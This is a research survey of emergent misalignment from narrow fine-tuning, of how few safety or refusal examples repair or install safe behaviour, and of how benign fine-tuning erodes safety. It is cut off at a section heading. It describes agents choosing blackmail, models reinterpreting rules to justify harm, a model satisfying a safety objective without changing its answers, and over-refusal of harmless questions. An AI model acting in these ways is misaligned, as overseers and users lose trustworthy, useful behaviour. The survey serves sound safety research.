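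The penalty had to be strong. With a small $\beta$, the model also seemed misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up its update produced general misalignment, because it had learned a weakened form of the general solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues excluded these models and compared the truly narrow solutions with general ones in three forms: a steering vector (a list of numbers added to a layer's activations), a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Each changed only one of the model's 48 layers.

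They measured efficiency by multiplying each finished update by a range of factors and recording the training loss at each length. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a shorter length, as the medical example would suggest. Its lowest loss was also lower than the other solution's, whereas in the example both fit the data perfectly.

Cross-entropy could explain part of the gap. A narrow solution has to recognise a medical question before it answers badly, and cross-entropy penalises occasional failures heavily. Suppose the general solution gives every training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105, while the narrow one gives 0.95 to the 95% of answers where it recognises the question as medical and 0.01 to the rest. The narrow solution's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.279. This is only a conjecture, and a capable model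 should rarely fail to recognise a medical question.

The test of stability replaced each update $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise orthogonal to $x$. At every noise level, and in all three forms, the loss of the narrow solution rose more. This may not be independent of the first result. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, as the formula suggests, a longer update also receives more noise. In the medical example, noise with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves the narrow solution's output on medical questions from 1 to about 0.7 or 1.3, while the output of the nearest solution only falls to 0.995.

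More convincingly, when Soligo, Turner and colleagues removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned. In the medical example, squared error would not produce this change, because its gradient at (0, 1) is zero. Cross-entropy always leaves some gradient, and here it points along (3, 1). Each further gain on medical questions then comes with a gain nine tenths as large on all other questions.

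A constraint may also stop working while it is still in place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained internal features linked to misalignment. This worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with continued training.

Very small datasets were an exception. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained repeatedly on about four distinct examples with a rank-1 adapter, or on 15 to 25 with rank 32, the model became only narrowly misaligned. With five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes produced general misalignment. These narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often than those trained with the penalty, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With so few examples, a model may reduce the loss by memorising details, which would remove the general solution's advantage.

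### Learning schedules, LoRA ranks and stopping times

If the choice of solution depended on accidents of training, a different learning-rate schedule might lead to a narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it, or cycled it up and down. They found no strong example of a schedule leading to a narrow solution.

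On a test of 24 questions, a run scored at most 16 to 17 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with higher training loss. The largest difference was about 2 points on 320 harmful requests and about 4 on 200 general questions, so most of the apparent advantage was noise from the small test. Lower training loss generally went with worse alignment. This agrees with the finding that the narrow solution fits the data less well, but the search was limited. All the runs used LoRA, their training losses converged, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum.

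LoRA itself could be part of the cause. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that an adapter with few parameters cannot build new features for a specific task, so it strengthens existing ones such as a misaligned persona. If so, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks and low both at high ranks and at very low ranks, where the adapter learns little. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, and average misalignment did peak at around rank 50.

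The evidence is weak, however. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the pattern came from two questions. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, which a limit on parameters would not explain. Cundy also stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192 to save memory, so rank was not the only thing that changed. The experiment had no full fine-tuning run for comparison.

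Training length has a clearer effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and saved the weights every few steps. Seven runs became misaligned. At the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of about 40. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly learned the task, and that stopping early can prevent it.

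This can be consistent with the medical example, in which both tendencies rise together from the first step, because a tendency can rise for some time before it changes what a model writes. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer start at −2 for code and −8 for general questions, and training raises both at the same rate. Insecure code becomes the more likely answer after a rise of 2, while bad general answers need a rise of 8. Early stopping would then work even though one shared feature drives both changes. A change at the early checkpoints could also go unnoticed because it is too small to reach statistical significance.

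### Whether different fine-tunes share a direction

If misalignment is a single feature of the pretrained model, different harmful datasets should strengthen the same one. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. They compared a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference as a direction. The directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. (These are directions in activation space, the space of a model's internal signals. Two quite different updates in weight space can shift the activations in the same direction.)

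Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement depends on the datasets having a similar format. Their results, averaged over layers, include these:

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
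| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from the activations lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. At least two directions can therefore lead to general misalignment in the same model.

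Li, Dai and colleagues also found that misalignment decreases with distance from the training data. They measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. The linear formula predicts this kind of relationship, because the inner product of two examples' gradients depends directly on how similar their activations are.

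The figure overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, and they show the layer with the best result. Still, the original models showed almost no such relationship, and on average neither did models prompted to act as an evil character. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona that affects every topic equally.

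### What the pretrained model and the data each contribute

The same data can have very different effects on different models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets with the same LoRA configuration and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training domain. For each behaviour, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero.

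Not all of this variation comes from what the models learned in pretraining. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven points on tests of capability, which may have raised its score. In 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, the adapters could not reach part of the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had less effect on that model.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The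 fine-tuning data fitted both values equally well, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

The breadth of the misalignment depends on the fine-tuning examples as well as the pretrained model. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment was lower in the code format in every comparison, by an average of 52.5%. The examples determine which features training strengthens, and those features then affect other behavior in ways that depend on the pretrained model.

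### Evidence from safety data

In principle, the same mechanism should let a few good examples produce broadly good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But both datasets restored behaviour the model had recently had, which is probably easier than teaching it something new.

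A more general reason to doubt that results from harmful data carry over is that harmful fine-tuning may only have to remove a thin layer of safety training, while safety fine-tuning has to add one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models lost more alignment, as one would expect if harmful fine-tuning mostly removes safety training. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusal training cannot fully explain the misalignment.

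When a small dataset contains only refusals, the nearest solution could also be to refuse everything, because the feature most of the examples share may be that they answer a user's request. Harmless examples with ordinary answers rule this out, much as the penalty ruled out general misalignment in the medical experiment. Nobody seems to have measured how efficient and stable narrow and general solutions are for refusals, so we don't know whether a general rule against harm has the same advantage there.

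Behavioural tests are more encouraging. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even for the least successful of the resulting models, the rate of harmful answers on a general test fell by about 56 percentage points.

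The model also learned more than to decline requests. Del Pinal and colleagues had another model write the safe responses according to different ethical theories. Models trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with utilitarian statements, and those trained on duty-based responses agreed more with statements about moral rules, even when the training covered only one category of harm. Training on deference to humans had a less clear effect.

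More complex behaviour seems to need more than demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent that could achieve its goals by unethical means such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons to the responses lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, did equally well on this test and better on a broader assessment.

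Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures occurred because safety training covered chat but hardly any tool use, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. This corresponds to the first term in the formula for a new input. As evidence, they found that training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat training reduced misalignment, even though the stories did not resemble the tests.

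Li, Wichers and colleagues combined both approaches by training models on documents explaining the intended principles, then on simple conversations that followed those principles. In similar tests of agents, misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Models trained on the documents first needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for comparable results, so the number of examples safety training needs depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

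OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs changed behaviour in situations similar to the training data, but that the difference shrank as the situations became less similar. Neither kind of document had a detectable effect in tests of agents. Li, Wichers and colleagues may have found different results partly because the effects they saw depended on fine-tuning that matched the documents.

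Models can also carry good behaviour into contexts where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested them where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on questions of gender equality, depending on the model, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. Checking each training example would not have revealed the problem, because none was wrong in its own context.

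## How far a small safety dataset reaches

Training on a single refusal can change how a model answers hundreds of other requests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removed nearly all of their safety. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on one example, a refusal of a request to get past security checks. The table gives the attack success rate on 330 harmful requests at each stage.

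| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up safer than they were originally. Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 hardly changed the result. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the same request about security checks, paired with a harmful answer. Ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, brought GPT-4.1 from 96.4% to 0%.

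### From one topic to others

Zhang and colleagues also varied the subject of the refusal. They started each time from a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with 95.2% of the test requests. These are most of the results:

| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Harm in general (three versions) | 0–0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
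| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the refusal about malware removed more than four fifths of the failures on a test that covers many other subjects. It may have done worse than the others because it concerns a request for code, while most test requests are for something else. Financial advice is harmless in most contexts, so refusing it may have little in common with refusing to help a criminal. But general harm had only three examples and every other subject had one, so the wording could matter as much as the subject.

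The linear approximation gives a rough idea of how one example can affect so many requests. With a single training example, the formula for a new input becomes

$$f(x') = f_0(x') + \frac{g'\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,r,$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients for the training request and the new one, and $r$ is the change in the training output. Suppose training raises the log-odds of refusing the training request from −3 to 3, so that $r = 6$. If another request also starts at −3 and the ratio of inner products is 0.8, it ends at 1.8, and the model refuses it 86% of the time. At a ratio of 0.4, it ends at −0.6, and the model refuses it 35% of the time. One refusal can therefore have a wide effect if harmful requests share a strong feature that already influences refusal.

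### Repairing old training and installing new behaviour

Zhang and colleagues repaired only models that had gone through safety training before the damage, and that training may have created the shared feature. If so, the single refusal reactivated old behaviour instead of teaching the model something new.

One of their variations supports this reading. They replaced the refusal with an exchange in which the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This brought the attack success rate to 0 in both Llama models, 19.6% in Mistral and 11.7% in Qwen. The exchange doesn't show which requests are harmful, so the models must already have had that information. Mistral and Qwen also ended fairly near their original rates with every example tried, as one would expect if each recovered its earlier training.

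*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a reasoning model. The model, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on long chains of reasoning. The original Qwen model responded safely to 82.8% of harmful requests, but s1.1-7B did so for only 38.3%. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on either ten or about 1,000 examples from each of three safety datasets. One dataset, from *STAR-1* (2025), has 1,000 examples that reason from written safety policies.

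| Dataset | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

The harmless questions in the last column sound dangerous. Ten examples restored refusals, but the model then also refused about half of these questions or more. The model trained on the full R1-ACT dataset refused far fewer of them because that dataset also contains harmless requests, whereas the ten examples drawn from it were all harmful. Xie and colleagues conclude that a few examples activate knowledge the model already has. The over-refusal suggests that ten examples activate something closer to a general habit of refusing than to a judgement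 about harm. Zhang and colleagues tested their repaired models on ordinary tasks, which include few questions that only sound dangerous, so those models may have had the same problem.

Teaching a model to refuse seems harder when it has had no earlier safety training. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 256 refusals, after which the models rarely complied with direct requests. But on four harder test sets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 11% to 27% of requests, depending on the set, and Mistral-7B with 6% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly with direct requests, so they could easily have missed a similar gap.

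Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a 1.7-billion-weight Portuguese model trained from scratch, so fine-tuning could not recover safety training from another developer. They and their colleagues tried preference training three times across two generations of the model, and each time it failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measure reached a perfect score while the model's own answers did not change. Supervised training on safety examples did work, after three rounds of changes to the data. On 218 new harmful requests, the final model's rate of safe responses had a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 94.1%. The attempt with the perfect score shows that a model can satisfy a safety objective without becoming safer, so counting the directions that the loss pins down can be misleading.

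None of these comparisons isolates the effect of earlier safety training, because the models, data and tests all differ. A direct test would start with two versions of a model that comply equally often with harmful requests, one that has lost its safety training and one that never had any. The experimenter would train both on the same single refusal, mixed with harmless examples. A much smaller effect on the model that never had safety training would mean that the other was mainly recovering old behaviour.

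### Safety and over-refusal as the dataset grows

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023), the standard early study of dataset size, found that a few hundred safety examples made models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests. Later experiments confirm the first finding but show that over-refusal depends more on the kind of example than on the number.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 general instructions, which gave it no safety training. They then added 600 to 1,800 harmful requests with safe responses.

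| Safety examples | Unsafe responses | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The last 800 examples prevented only six more unsafe responses out of 2,000, and over-refusal barely changed. However, the harmful test requests came from the same source as the training requests, so the early plateau shows how quickly the model learned that source but is weak evidence about coverage of other sources.

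Li, Yu and colleagues also compared small random samples with full datasets, using public tests that included jailbreaks. TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core contain only harmful requests, while WildJailbreak also contains harmless ones. The rates below are averages over six safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B: over-refusal |
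|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% | 5.1% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% | 2.8% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 3.1% | 48% | 4.2% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 51% | 3.9% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% | 10.2% | 33% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% | 10.1% | 28% |

Using 8 to 100 times as much data from the same source usually made little difference, and the choice of source often mattered more. The exceptions were WildJailbreak in Llama and TRIDENT-Edge in Qwen, where the full dataset cut unsafe responses by about 40% to 45%. Some of that gain may come from longer training. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs on larger datasets took many more steps.

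Adding the missing kind of example had a much larger effect on over-refusal. When Li, Yu and colleagues combined 1,200 refusals with 1,200 harmless questions that sound dangerous, over-refusal on their own test fell from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe responses rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. In the two-feature refusal rule, a harmless example likewise ruled out a model that refuses everything in English.

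Other studies add safety examples while fine-tuning an already safe model on an ordinary task. In that setting, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) finds diminishing gains in safety and a noticeable rise in over-refusal as the number of safety examples grows. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off, but its results depend strongly on the source of the safety examples. A few examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the attack success rate, while a larger share of examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, possibly because some of its responses are poor. A dataset-size curve measured with one source of examples may therefore not apply to another.

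### Languages, tenses and agent tasks

The translation tests by Neuwinger and colleagues showed gaps ranging from large to negligible, but compliance with harmful requests can be far higher in languages with little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, without any attempt to weaken its refusals.

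A model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. If it writes poor Tajik, for example, its answers may be useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one judge to score harmfulness and another to score compliance in fine-tuned Llama models. Compliance was generally higher, because some answers were safe without being refusals. In the smallest model, with a billion weights, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. This makes it risky to compare a compliance rate from one study with an unsafe-response rate from another.

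*PAST2HARM* (2026) finds that models refuse past-tense requests less reliably, and attributes this to safety data written mostly in the present tense. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training otherwise identical models with and without past-tense examples in their safety data.

Agent tasks differ from refusal data in more ways, because the model uses tools, works through long documents and comes across opportunities to misbehave that no user has asked it to take. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents took such opportunities, averaged over its evaluations. The rate was 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.3% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.5% for GPT-5.4-nano and 62.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In more than half of its misaligned cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the opportunity was inappropriate but took it anyway. This suggests that the model often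 fails to act on its judgement, and more examples of recognising harm might not fix that.

These differences between models can't be attributed to the size of their safety datasets, because the companies' training differs in many other ways. The curves from Li, Yu and colleagues come from tests of single requests, so they don't show how well a small dataset covers agent tasks or long conversations.

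A small dataset can still improve results on difficult requests. In *STAR-1*, 1,000 examples raised the safety of reasoning models by an average of 21.4% on WildChat and 35.4% on WildJailbreak, two tests with longer and more varied prompts. Larger models gained less, probably because they were safer to begin with.

### Why dissimilar examples should add more

Different refusals seem to produce similar gradients, at least in their output patterns. If so, a second similar refusal should add little to what the first one pins down, and a dissimilar example should add more. This inference relies on the linear approximation, and the calculation below makes it more precise.

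Suppose $n$ refusals have gradients of length 1, with cosine similarity $\rho$ between any two of them. A new request has a gradient of the same length and a similarity of $c$ to each refusal. If training raises the refusal score of every training example by 1, the score of the new request rises by

$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and very similar refusals ($\rho = 0.9$), one refusal raises the new score by 0.50, two raise it by 0.53 and a hundred raise it by 0.555. The increase cannot exceed $c/\rho$, or 0.556, however many refusals are added. With the same $c$ and $\rho = 0.2$, two refusals raise the score by 0.83. The same reasoning suggests choosing examples with a high extrapolation score, since the existing data constrain those inputs least.

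Li, Yu and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones, then picked 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core that covered as many of these features as possible for their length. A Llama model trained on these examples gave unsafe responses to 8.9% of requests, averaged over the six safety tests, compared with 13.1% for one trained on a random selection. Most of the gain was on jailbreaks, where the rate fell from 24.3% to 17.3% on one test and from 19.7% to 10.0% on another.

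However, a selection that covered as few features as possible scored 13.2%, almost the same as the random one. It should have done clearly worse if coverage of these features were all that mattered. Li, Yu and colleagues also reported only how often responses were unsafe for this comparison, so part of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more requests in general.

Choosing examples on which the model fails may work even better. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies reasoning models whose internal tendency to refuse drops sharply just before they answer. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced the attack success rate to between 1.0% and 2.5%, and training on only the 700 that showed this drop made the models about as safe. When another language model chose the examples, it took 5,616 of them to get similar results. In the linear formula, examples on which the model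 fails have a large required change $r$, so they can be useful even if their gradients are similar.

Varying the setting also helped in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises in reinforcement learning. The model then improved faster on tests of agents, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it fits the idea that features that stay constant across a dataset leave weights undetermined.

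Similarity to the test can be a poor guide to which data will help. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in agents as much with three million tokens of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas as with about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The gradients from such conversations may overlap with those from agent tasks in ways that aren't apparent from the text, but nobody seems to have measured this.

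*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, is the widest test of transfer between subjects. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained for equally long on the standard mixture, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that they had not trained on. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the new model did significantly worse on three others.

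They then restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. In the reverse experiment, training on data without health or science conversations improved the model's results on nine of ten health evaluations. Training on a narrow subject can therefore improve a model's behavior broadly, just as it can worsen it broadly in emergent misalignment. But a dataset on a narrow subject isn't necessarily small, and 5% of a large training run may be far more data than a few hundred refusals.

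### Training on reasons and principles

Responses that explain why the model refuses can also make a dataset more informative, without any new requests. Kim and Kim compared three kinds of response to the same 256 harmful requests. The table shows the average compliance rate on their four harder test sets.

| Response in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 25% | 27% |
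| Stock refusal and rationale | 21% | 16% |
| Rationale only | 20% | 15% |

The rationales reduced compliance in both models, and much more in Mistral. They also made the responses longer, which gave the models more text to learn from, so the reasons themselves may not explain the whole effect. Over-refusal was lower when the rationale named the requested action. Llama then answered 80% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 66% when the rationale referred only to "such a request". Compliance with direct harmful requests was slightly higher with the specific rationale, at 4% to 5% instead of 2% to 3%.

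The quality of the reasoning had a large effect in the experiments on ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The misalignment rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. The users' dilemmas were the same in both cases, so the number of examples doesn't explain most of what made this dataset effective.

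Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, with and without earlier training on documents that explained the intended principles. The documents improved the results at every size. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misalignment fell close to zero even without the documents. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, rather than achieve something that examples alone can't. However, the test was too easy to show a difference between the two methods at that point, and the curves come from a single training seed.

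Another experiment compared three sets of principles built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third had many detailed subrules. The explanations and the subrules both reduced misalignment, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harmful behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted rules this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

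Models can also learn to apply principles that were absent from training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles supplied in the prompt. These models followed new principles better than models given them in an ordinary system prompt, including in medicine and finance, which the training had not covered. Serious violations also became rarer. With this approach, the weights need to contain fewer rules, but someone still has to write a principle that covers the case.

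*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead trains models to make their behaviour agree with the principles they state. It used 756 examples from eight of ten request categories, and agreement also improved in the other two. A model could state a bad principle and follow it consistently, so agreement does not measure safety.

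## Whether later fine-tuning undoes safety, and whether it can be shielded

People often fine-tune a safety-trained model again, for example to make it better at mathematics or at summarising conversations. Afterwards it often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary datasets. Another language model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

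| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The effect depends heavily on the model. Under full fine-tuning, a hundred mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score to 3.42, close to the 3.86 produced by a hundred examples of bad medical advice. The same problems barely affected the Llama model, and with LoRA, Llama's score did not change on two of the three datasets. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for Qwen.

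### Why a random update should do almost no harm

If safe behaviour depends on few directions, this damage is surprising. By the Fisher formula, a random update of length $\eta$ raises the safety loss on average by

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}F}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}F$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $n$ the number of weights, so the second factor is the average eigenvalue. Suppose that 100 directions have an eigenvalue of 100 and the rest of the eight billion have 0. The average eigenvalue is then 0.00000125, and a random update of length 1 raises the safety loss by about 0.0000006. An update of the same length along one of the 100 sensitive directions would raise it by 50.

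Fine-tuning on harmless data must therefore move the weights along the sensitive directions much more than chance would predict. The new task's gradient may point partly towards these directions from the start, or it may turn towards them as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues argue for the second explanation.

### How training could turn towards sensitive directions

Their explanation requires three conditions, which they collectively call the alignment instability condition. First, the Fisher matrix for the safety data must have a few large eigenvalues, with the rest close to zero. Second, the gradient of the new task must start out nearly orthogonal to the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The third condition, which they call curvature coupling, is that this gradient must turn towards those eigenvectors during training at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

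A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this works. Let the safety loss be $w_1^2/2$, so that $w_1$ is sensitive and $w_2$ is free, and let the loss on the new task be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)^2.$$

The gradient at the start is (0, −1), so the first small step changes only $w_2$. Once $w_2$ has increased, the second term makes later steps increase $w_1$ too. Training ends at (1, 1), where the new loss is 0 and the safety loss is 0.5.

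In general, if the steps are very small, the weights after a training time $t$ are

$$\theta(t) = \theta^* - t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the starting point, $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss there, and $H$ is that loss's matrix of second derivatives. In the example $Hg = (1, -2)$, so $w_1$ is about $t^2/2$ and the safety loss is about $t^4/8$. Doubling a short training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16. The formula is accurate only for short training times. At $t = 1$ it gives 0.125, while the true value is 0.023.

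For the general case, Springer and colleagues prove that

$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\epsilon\,t - O(t^3).$$

$P$ keeps only the movement along the sensitive directions, and $F^{1/2}$ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. $\epsilon$ bounds the initial overlap, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The safety loss is approximately half the square of the left-hand side. They conclude that this loss grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2t^4$.

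That conclusion needs more than the three conditions, because the Fisher formula has an error of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ can be larger than any multiple of $t^4$. Suppose we change the example so that safe behaviour depends on $w_1 - w_2^2/2$ instead of $w_1$, and the safety loss is half the square of this quantity. The Fisher matrix at the start, $g$ and $\gamma$ are all unchanged, so the three conditions still hold. But $w_1 \approx t^2/2$ and $w_2 \approx t$, so the two terms cancel to order $t^2$ and the safety loss grows only as $t^6$. This happens because the set of weights that fit the safety data curves along with the training path. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but their result then requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation.

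Initial overlap also changes the prediction. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, the bound is negative at first, and the overlap can produce a safety loss that grows as $t^2$. For small $t$ this is much larger than $t^4$, so damage from curvature starts more slowly than damage from overlap. The fourth-power law would fit a model that stays safe for a while and then fails quickly better than it fits earlier research, cited by Springer and colleagues, in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps.

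### What the experiments tested

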